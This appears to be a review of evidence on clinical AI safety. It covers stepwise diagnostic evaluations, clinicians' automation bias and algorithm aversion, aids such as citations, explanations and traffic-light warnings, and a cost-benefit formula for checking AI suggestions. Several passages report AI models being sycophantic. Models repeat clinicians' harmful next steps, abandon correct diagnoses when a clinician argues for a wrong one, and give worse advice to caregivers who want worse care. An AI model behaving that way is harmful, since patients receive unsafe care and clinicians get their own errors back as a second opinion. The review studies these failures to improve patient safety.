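A hospital stay, unlike a consultation, involves a series of decisions, and a system that ends with the right diagnosis may have given dangerous advice earlier. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases in stages to find out how often this happens. The cases were 96 admissions to a cardiology department in China, 96 from the American hospital records database MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from the public benchmark ASCENT. At each stage, the AI system received only the evidence available by then and had to list likely diagnoses, recommend tests and treatment, and decide whether the patient should stay in hospital.

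Clinicians rated a sample of these decisions for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and the researchers called a decision potentially unsafe if it scored 2 or more. The raters knew each patient's final diagnosis but had to judge the decision on the evidence available at the time. Among cases where the system reached an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% of the Chinese cases, 76.2% of the MIMIC-IV cases and 39.6% of the ASCENT cases included at least one potentially unsafe decision.

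These shares are high partly because a long stay involves many decisions, any of which could be unsafe. In the Chinese cases, 23% of decisions at admission and 28% of those at intermediate stages were potentially unsafe. If a stay involved four independent decisions, each with a 25% chance of being unsafe, about 68% of stays would include at least one unsafe decision. The shares also rise with the average number of decision points per case, which was 2.7 in ASCENT, 4.8 at the Chinese hospital and 5.8 in MIMIC-IV.

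The results also depend on which systems were tested. Data rules barred sending the MIMIC-IV records to outside AI services, so the researchers tested only four systems on them, all built on fairly small models that anyone can download. They used the same four on ASCENT. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading commercial model, only on the Chinese cases. It reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of them, but 35.2% of these acceptably diagnosed cases included a potentially unsafe decision. That rate is much better than the average, but a hospital that checked only the final diagnosis would have missed the unsafe decisions.

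The most common failure in the Chinese cases was again an omission, leaving out an urgent action (42.0%), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15.0%).

Chen and colleagues also tested how the system responds to objections. In 150 cases, they gave it different kinds of feedback at its first error and then let it continue. The system corrected the error in 24.8% of cases when the feedback only rejected the decision and asked it to reconsider, and in 73.6% when the feedback explained what was wrong, what to do instead and why. Presenting the explanation as a structured list or as ordinary prose made little difference.

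Fixing the error did not always make the patient safe. A new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within the next two stages after 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. The size of this difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 19 percentage points. Only 39.6% of the explained corrections led to a full recovery, with the error fixed, the next decision defensible and no new unsafe problem. One likely reason is that the systems kept relying on a correction after new test results made it outdated. A doctor who corrects a model should probably check its later advice just as carefully. The doctor would also have to find the error first, which the experiment did not require.

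These rates depend heavily on who judges the harm. A language model that graded all the decisions classified 50.0% of them as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinicians' reference standard. That standard was not very firm either, because when ten of the clinicians rated the same 50 errors, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on whether the potential harm was at least moderate. Automatic grading was easier in NOHARM because doctors had already set the harm grades, and the grader only had to match each reply to their list.

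### How the doctor's own opinion changes the advice

A doctor who consults a language model often has a diagnosis in mind and may include it in the question. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used eight models in 21 versions, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each version received the case alone, the case with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, or the case with a list that omitted the correct diagnosis and included steps an inexperienced doctor might plausibly take. They ran each version 20 times per case and condition, and instructed the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

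Expert input raised the share of replies that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and misleading input lowered it by 5.4. The gain and the loss are not directly comparable, because the expert's list contained the answer, so a model could improve by copying it, while the misleading list only left the answer out. The loss from misleading input ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

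The models also repeated the bad next steps, which clinicians had graded by the harm they could cause, from mild to fatal. On average, a model repeated 58.4% of the mildly harmful steps and 32.1% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of its 20 runs. A doctor usually asks only once, so the chance of seeing a particular harmful step is lower. Only 5.3% of the potentially fatal steps appeared in more than half of the runs. When a model does repeat one, the doctor gets their own mistake back as a second opinion, with no sign of where it came from.

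A model that resists bad arguments may also resist good ones. When a clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97.0% of the time, compared with 5.6% to 7.3% for the versions of GPT-5 that reasoned first. But when those GPT-5 versions were wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, they changed their answer in only about 27% of cases. Adding a sentence in which the clinician admitted to being unsure was simpler and worked better than choosing a model that rarely changes its answer. It recovered most or all of the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input in the three models tested, and it kept the benefit of expert input. It was less reliable at preventing the most dangerous next steps, especially with GPT-5.

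Those models are now about a year old or more, but newer ones have a similar weakness. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 in conversations with simulated caregivers. When the caregiver wanted worse care for the patient, the share of cases in which good advice turned bad within five exchanges rose by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

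### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

Patients who ask a chatbot directly may have no doctor to check the answer, which is why the test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues attracted so much attention. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, describes 60 written scenarios from 21 specialties. Three physicians decided how urgent each one was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers presented each scenario under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race and insurance and whether somebody played down the symptoms, which produced 960 replies.

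ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. It also over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well on strokes and severe allergic reactions, where the danger is obvious. In one asthma scenario, it listed early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. The odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when other people played down the symptoms, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*.

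OpenAI responded that the study misinterpreted how people use the service (Tangermann, *ChatGPT Health Is Staggeringly Bad at Recognizing Life-Threatening Medical Emergencies*). Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected in more detail in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. The study's test required an answer from A to D, told the service to use only the information in the message and ruled out clarifying questions, which is not how a frightened patient uses a chatbot. They gave five other models an asthma case 25 times with the lettered choices and 25 times without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it every time when it answered in its own words. GPT-5.2 was correct 4 times with the letters and 25 times without them. Two Claude models were correct every time in both formats.

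Some of their other results fit this explanation less well. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 versions of both the asthma case and a diabetic emergency when given the original study's prompts, including the letters. Across 17 scenarios, switching to ordinary patient messages raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also could not access ChatGPT Health itself. Their work is a good reason not to treat 52% as the rate at which the service fails real users, but it doesn't show that the real rate is low.

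Newer chatbots did better than ChatGPT Health in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested them on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 advised less urgent care than needed (under-triage) in 4 of 50 replies to high-risk questions, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The two tests used different questions, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

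### From potential harm to actual injury

These figures describe what could happen if somebody followed the advice unchecked, not how often patients are injured. Wu and colleagues say their rates apply to the selected cases and are not rates of real clinical events, and Chen and colleagues warn against misreading their figures in the same way. A bad suggestion injures a patient only if a doctor or the patient acts on it, everyone who sees the case later misses the mistake, and the patient is unlucky.

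The number of injuries depends partly on how many harmful suggestions doctors stop. As a made-up example, suppose 100 of every 1,000 suggestions could cause severe harm, doctors stop 60 of those, and one in 20 of the remaining 40 injures a patient. Two suggestions in every 1,000 would then cause an injury. If doctors stopped only 20 of the 100, four would.

Assuming that a doctor follows the advice exactly is especially pessimistic for omissions, because it means the doctor adds nothing to the plan. Many doctors would order an obvious blood test even if the model's advice left it out. However, test cases can be easier than real ones. Wu and colleagues added missing details to some of their cases so that the questions had clear answers. In real use, those details can stay missing, as when the warfarin software never received the note about the antibiotic.

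In a deployment in African primary care that Chen and colleagues cite, 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations (58%) reached the final clinical documentation, though these did not necessarily injure patients.

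## How well do clinicians catch wrong suggestions, and what helps them?

In the African deployment, 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations never reached the clinical record. The catch rate, which is the share of wrong suggestions that a check detects, was at most 42%, because clinicians may have left out some of the 48 without noticing that they were wrong. Figures like this are rare because nobody in an ordinary clinic sorts suggestions into right and wrong as they arrive. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers write patient cases, put mistakes into the advice and record how doctors respond.

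### Doctors who follow wrong advice

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary references. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The researchers planned subtle errors that a trained doctor should still be able to identify, according to the registry entry in Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*.

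Doctors offered error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and doctors offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. The groups saw different advice in only three cases, so the drop in scores on those three was presumably about twice the average drop. It was probably larger still among doctors who read the advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

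The trial had no group working without AI, so the 14-point gap combines the harm done by misleading advice with the loss of the help that the first group received. A doctor who ignored ChatGPT altogether might also have scored below 84.9%. The 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from bad advice, but it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Wrong AI suggestions can make clinicians less accurate than they would be alone. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians in a study that *From model failure to system harm* summarises. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI, according to McKnight's Senior Living. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard AI model and fell by 11.3 points with one that the researchers had made systematically biased.

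Clinicians also accepted wrong suggestions from earlier software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unneeded drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

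A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have reached the same wrong answer independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) estimated how often this happens by running their AI assistant in every consultation but hiding its suggestions in some. Thirteen Spanish family doctors conducted 260 difficult consultations by voice with simulated patients. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The matches with hidden suggestions presumably occurred because the cases misled both the doctor and the assistant. Only the 17-point difference could be due to seeing the suggestion, and it was not statistically significant. Overall, showing the suggestions raised the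 share of consultations with a correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

### Good advice that doctors leave out

Wu and colleagues found the opposite failure in a randomised study using cases from their NOHARM benchmark. They asked 101 American generalist physicians to write management plans for six cases each: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still lower than leading models alone.

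The chat transcripts help explain the shortfall. GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that the physician left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, including the mistaken ones, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4. The physicians and the model were therefore missing different things. The physicians also didn't use the assistant much. Those who consulted it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and some never opened it.

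Leaving a recommendation out of a plan is weaker evidence of distrust than rejecting it, because a busy physician may take some follow-up for granted. Even so, a plan that omits a needed test is incomplete, whether the doctor disagreed with the suggestion or skimmed past it. The scoring also ignored money, so an extra test of doubtful value carried little penalty. In a clinic, somebody would have to pay for that test and explain the result.

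Distrust probably accounts for part of the problem. Medical Economics describes "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate, and reports that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with medical AI did no better than the AI alone.

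### Measuring the two failures separately

A clinician checking suggestions can make two kinds of error: accepting a wrong suggestion or rejecting a correct one, which is called a false override. An overall accuracy score does not separate the two. Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 are wrong. Assume that rejecting a wrong suggestion always prevents a mistake and that rejecting a correct suggestion always causes a mistake.

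| | Wrong suggestions rejected (of 100) | Correct suggestions rejected (of 900) | Final mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 10 | 10 | 90 + 10 = 100 |
| Ward B | 70 | 70 | 30 + 70 = 100 |

Both wards make the right decision 90% of the time, but Ward A accepts nearly every suggestion and catches only 10% of the wrong ones. Ward B catches 70% of them but rejects seven times as many correct suggestions as Ward A. If accepting a wrong suggestion did five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, Ward A's mistakes would do about twice as much harm as Ward B's (460 units against 220).

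An aid can change these rates in two ways. It may make doctors more suspicious or more trusting of all advice, so that catches and false overrides rise or fall together. Like moving the threshold on a sepsis alarm, this shift in trust exchanges one kind of error for the other. Or the aid may improve discrimination, helping doctors tell good suggestions from bad ones, so that they catch more of the bad without overriding more of the good. A shift in trust can still be worthwhile, depending on how often the tool is wrong. A hospital that trained its doctors to be sceptical of a poor model might have to undo the training when a better one arrived.

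### Citations

Many clinical tools show the sources behind an answer so that doctors can check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how doctors use these citations. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks on skin disease and answers with links to the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own.

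Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they used CORA, an AI system. Across 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, doctors adopted CORA's answer 64.3% of the time if it was correct and kept their own 64.6% of the time if theirs was.

Those averages hide large differences depending on whether the doctor thought a citation supported CORA's answer. The table shows how often doctors gave up their own answer.

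| | CORA right, doctor wrong at first | CORA wrong, doctor right at first |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| No citation seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

When no citation seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors resisted it in 23 of 25 decisions, or 92%. When one did, they resisted in 8 of 23, or 34.8%. Doctors accepted both good and bad advice more often when a citation seemed to support it, which looks like a shift in trust. If anything, they seem to have been worse at telling good advice from bad in those cases. Without apparent support, doctors were 26 percentage points more likely to give up their own answer when CORA was right than when it was wrong. With apparent support, the gap was 12 points.

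Citations were still useful for judging whether CORA was right. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they thought none did. It is therefore sensible for doctors to trust supported answers more. The danger is the few wrong answers that look well supported, perhaps because the cited passage is about the right disease but doesn't settle the question. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a tool should show whether a source proves the answer or only matches its topic, but this idea still needs a trial.

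The denominators are only 23 and 25, so a few different decisions would change the percentages a good deal. The 95% interval for resistance to apparently supported wrong answers runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations, so the questions with misleading citations may have been harder. No group saw CORA's answers without citations or reconsidered the questions without CORA, so the study can't show how much of the overall gain came from the citations. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a weaker model than those behind today's leading tools. A better model would probably produce fewer wrong answers, but doctors might find the remaining ones just as convincing.

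### Explanations and experience

Another common proposal is for the AI to explain its reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with their biased model. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% with explanations added, a difference that could be due to chance.

Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied AI explanations by having 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions with AI help. The study compared four versions of the AI's output, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Some users saw only a prediction and its confidence. Others also saw similar images, a heat map of the areas that influenced the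 prediction, or a plain-language explanation written by a language model.

The written explanations affected the public most, raising accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowering it by about 21% when it was wrong, as lead researcher Orson Xu says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. For these users, explanations mostly increased trust. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students doing the same task deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced physicians did. Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while beginners may treat it as further evidence for the advice.

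Other experiments also found that experience protects doctors, though only partly. Among the most experienced readers in the mammogram study, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong, a large drop, though smaller than the beginners'. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 simulation in breast imaging, found that more training greatly lowered the odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). Only 20 residents took part, so the true effect may well be smaller. Hospitals can choose who works with a tool unsupervised, even though they can't quickly give junior doctors more experience.

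Experience may not help much if doctors fail to notice that the tool is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians evidence about how well a treatment worked in two groups that an AI had classified differently. In the first experiment the treatment worked equally well in both groups, and in the second it worked in neither, so the evidence contradicted the AI both times. The physicians kept trusting the classification, and in the second experiment they also failed to realise that the treatment was useless.

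*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to check independently. If so, an explanation helps most when it points to something the doctor can quickly confirm, such as a blood result or a mark on the scan. A well-argued explanation with nothing to look up gives the doctor more to read without making mistakes easier to find.

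### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may find it hard to think of another. In the skin study, people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. According to Columbia DBMI, the effect was particularly strong when a written explanation came first. This seems to suggest that doctors should always make up their own minds before looking at the AI's answer.

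In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after working through a case. In both groups, the system then compared its opinion with the physician's, listing agreements and disagreements and criticising each proposed diagnosis. The physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they consulted the AI first and 82% when they consulted it second.

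The difference between the two orders could easily have been due to chance, and the trial could reliably detect only a gap of about 10 points or more. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for the patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

These results are compatible with the skin study. The AI in this trial scored about 87% alone, 12 points more than the unaided physicians, so deferring to it would usually have improved their answers. If the AI had been worse than the physicians, the same deference would have lowered their scores. Everett and colleagues planted no errors and did not report separate rates for good and bad advice. Taken together, the two studies probably mean that seeing the AI's answer first increases trust in it, which helps on average when the tool is better than the doctor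 but hurts in the cases where it is wrong.

Consulting the AI second has another drawback if the doctor's opinion goes into the prompt, because the AI may repeat it. In this trial, physicians in the AI-second group pasted in their answers along with the case. The researchers compared 58 cases, half from each group. The AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the prompt included them, but in 3% of cases where it did not. Instructing the AI to analyse the case independently did not prevent this. Doctors could probably avoid the problem by writing down their own view, letting the AI analyse the case without it, and then comparing the two.

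The comparison may be the most valuable part of the system, because a list of disagreements could help doctors who might otherwise skim past good advice. In an earlier trial using the same cases and scoring, access to ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' performance. Everett and colleagues credit their structured workflow for the better result in the later trial. But physicians in that trial had more experience with AI (8% were using it for the first time, compared with 32% in the earlier trial), so comparing the two trials doesn't isolate the effect of the workflow. After consulting the AI, physicians scored lower on the final diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases and higher in 52.

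### Warnings and second models

Citations, explanations and reading order leave doctors to decide which suggestions to doubt. A warning about a particular suggestion could help them doubt the right ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

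Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The result does not separate cases with good advice from cases with bad advice, so it is unclear whether the traffic light helped physicians find the wrong recommendations or the whole display made them wary of every recommendation. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain.

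General wariness would have helped in this trial because half of the recommendations were wrong. In the Jabbour experiment, bad predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points and standard ones raised it by 2.9. If those figures held for another tool, ignoring its advice would raise average accuracy only when the tool was wrong more than about 20% of the time, since 0.2 × 11.3 is about equal to 0.8 × 2.9. By this rough calculation, which treats all mistakes as equally serious, an aid that makes clinicians warier in general could raise scores in a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong and lower them in a hospital whose tool is wrong one time in 20.

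Even so, warnings about individual cases have a better chance than any of the other aids of helping doctors tell right suggestions from wrong ones. A rating from other models gives the doctor new information about the suggestion, whereas a fluent explanation from the original model may only restate its mistake. The benefit depends on the other models being right when the first is wrong. They may make the same mistakes, and then a green light would make a bad suggestion look safer. A trial could show whether the warnings help by reporting how often doctors accepted right and wrong suggestions with each colour of light.

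A second model can also revise the advice before the doctor sees it. Wu and colleagues tried three arrangements on the NOHARM cases: a model reviewing its own answer, a chain in which one model revised another's, and a group whose answers a final model combined. Any gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and a badly chosen team could do worse than one good model alone. Review by a different model beat self-review by 2.6 percentage points, probably because models from different companies make partly different mistakes.

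This kind of review doesn't depend on the doctor's vigilance. The score that improved penalises both bad and missing recommendations, so a reviewer could not raise it simply by deleting everything doubtful. The advice itself seems to have improved, but the researchers did not test it with physicians or report how often a reviewer made a correct answer wrong. Doctors would still have to catch any remaining errors.

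More discussion among models can also go wrong. In *AI CONSILIUM*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had models write opinions on published cases in the roles of different specialists, then combine them through several rounds of review. The combined reports scored higher than the original opinion on all five criteria the two shared, including factual grounding. But Bokov and colleagues note that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view. They also cite a comparison in which systems of cooperating agents were only moderately more accurate than single models, but used more than ten times as much text and took more than twice as long. When two models disagree, a hospital might prefer to show the doctor both opinions rather than have a third model reconcile them.

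### Doctors who improve bad advice

Many treatment decisions, unlike those discussed so far, allow a doctor to do something between accepting a suggestion and rejecting it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied one such decision: how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis, and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Their software looked up similar past patients and recommended the treatment after which the fewest had died. In the records of 6,928 patients, following its recommendations appeared to work better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but that advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case.

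The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases each. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance, and the researchers called the highest-rated ones optimal. Each physician decided one case alone and saw one of three kinds of advice on the rest. The researchers expected vaguer advice to leave doctors freer to reason for themselves and so protect them from the software's mistakes.

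| What the physician saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected rate if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw vaguer advice, a list of options to avoid. They also did far better than they would have by following the software's recommendations. Their apparent advantage over physicians with no AI, 56.3% against 47.1%, could be due to chance.

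Part of the explanation is that doctors adapted the advice. The single recommendation did create some unthinking reliance. Physicians chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was similar for good and poor recommendations. But when the recommendation was poor, they more often picked a neighbouring plan, perhaps taking the advice on fluids and changing the vasopressor. In those cases, neighbouring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and one said it felt as if somebody were watching and judging the decision.

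A study that recorded only whether doctors followed the recommendation would have counted these improved plans as rejections. It would have missed that even wrong advice can help by prompting a doctor to think. But the experiment covered only hard cases, and critical care physicians know a great deal about sepsis. The surgeon asking about kidney disease may not know which part of a bad plan to change.

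### How far the experiments apply to real clinics

These studies need planted errors, but the errors make the advice much worse than a good tool's. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the warning trial and in the group given flawed advice in the Qazi trial, as were 12 of the last 40 in the mammogram study. Seeing several obvious errors in an hour may make a doctor more alert than seeing one subtle error in a month. The mammogram researchers tried to avoid this by making the first ten suggestions correct, but that may have led participants to trust the tool more than they would normally trust a new product. It is hard to say whether, overall, these studies overstate or understate how well clinicians catch wrong suggestions.

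Written cases also remove some of the pressure of a clinic. Doctors in the Qazi trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and no patients were waiting. According to an editorial published with the Jabbour study and quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, time pressure would probably make automation bias worse. But doctors working from written cases, as in most of these experiments, can't ask the patient anything. In the warfarin example, one question about new medicines would have exposed the mistake.

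The mistakes planted in these experiments are also mostly wrong answers, such as a false diagnosis or a poor choice of treatment, whereas most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. The experiments may therefore overstate how many dangerous errors doctors catch. A traffic light that rates what the AI wrote seems unlikely to reveal that the AI left out a blood test, but a second model or an independent plan from the doctor could include the test.

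There is less evidence from real clinics, and it is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot used with patients on their way to a specialist. The researchers examined doctors' notes for signs of copying from the chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but the notes could have looked the same whether doctors checked every assessment carefully or never read one.

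## How much checking is a suggestion worth?

A doctor who checks every suggestion uses time that other patients need and will sometimes reject good advice, but checking none of them passes every mistake on to a patient. Which policy is better depends on how often the software is wrong, how much harm a mistake does and how good the check is. A short formula can combine these, much as the treatment threshold combines harm and benefit.

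### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a suggestion is wrong with probability e, and following a wrong one costs H. A check catches a share s of wrong suggestions (the catch rate) and rejects a share f of correct ones (the false override rate). Each false override loses B, and every check costs c in time and attention. On average the check prevents harm worth e × s × H, so it pays when

e × s × H > (1 − e) × f × B + c

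This example uses invented values of H = 100, B = 5, c = 0.3, s = 65% and f = 5%. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios matter. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, a check prevents 1.30 units of harm and causes 0.545, so it is well worth doing. If the software is wrong 0.5% of the time, a check prevents 0.325 units and causes 0.549, so it does more harm than good. The break-even error rate is about 0.84%, or one wrong suggestion in 119.

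That figure depends heavily on how much a mistake costs. If a mistake costs 10 instead of 100, checking is worthwhile only when the software is wrong more than 8% of the time. If it costs 1,000, checking is worthwhile even when only one suggestion in 1,200 is wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives nearly the same rule for scanned documents, and concludes that no single confidence cut-off suits items whose errors have different consequences. A hospital likewise needs different checking rules for vaccination reminders and chemotherapy doses.

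A catch rate of 65% may be too high. Clinicians in the African deployment stopped at most 42% of harmful recommendations, and at that rate the break-even rises to 1.3%. The best system on the NOHARM benchmark was still above that, giving advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases. If the invented costs are roughly right, doctors should still check today's best tools on questions of that difficulty.

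### Better tools and rarer errors

Once a tool is accurate enough, routine checking is no longer worthwhile, but each remaining error is as dangerous as before. With the values above, a tool that is wrong 2% of the time makes 20 mistakes per 1,000 suggestions, and checking lets seven through. A tool that is wrong 0.8% of the time falls just below the break-even point, so nobody checks it and all eight of its mistakes get through. The more accurate tool saves doctors 1,000 checks but doesn't make patients safer.

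*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reaches a similar result for workers who choose how long to search each AI draft for a mistake. If they know the tool's true error rate and spend the optimal amount of time searching, a better tool makes their work faster, but the share of drafts with an undetected mistake stays the same until the tool is good enough to leave unchecked. After that, further improvement reduces the mistakes that reach patients. For example, an unchecked tool that is wrong 0.1% of the time lets through only one mistake per 1,000 drafts.

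The formula also treats the catch rate as fixed, but people search less well for things they seldom find. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this prevalence effect in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways too, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap. But seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were clearly visible, since all six laboratory readers found them.

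*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies found larger effects, so the average effect may be somewhat too high.

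These experiments concern rare objects in images, and the results may not hold for wrong AI suggestions. If they do, doctors using a better tool will catch a smaller share of its mistakes and also reject less of its good advice. Suppose the catch rate falls from 65% to 50% and false overrides from 5% to 3%. The break-even rises only from 0.84% to 0.90%, because the two changes nearly cancel out, but the share of mistakes that get past the check rises from 35% to 50%.

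The effect is also hard to remove. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare the targets were. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known errors, an obvious way to keep people alert, did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

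Readers probably catch an even smaller share of omissions, because they have to think of what is absent. Direct medical evidence is scarce. The nearest measurement comes from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts reviewing AI ratings of teaching videos caught 51% of planted false positives and 40% of planted false negatives. In a clinical example from *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, the advice is to review a glaucoma patient in six months. That could pass a first look, but he needs a review in three months because he may not be taking his treatment reliably.

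If reading a reply catches only 30% of omissions, the break-even rate for omissions rises to 1.8%. A doctor could catch more by writing an independent plan and comparing the two, but that takes longer. If it catches 60% and takes 1.5 units instead of 0.3, it is the better check only when more than 4% of replies leave out something important. It therefore suits difficult cases better than routine ones.

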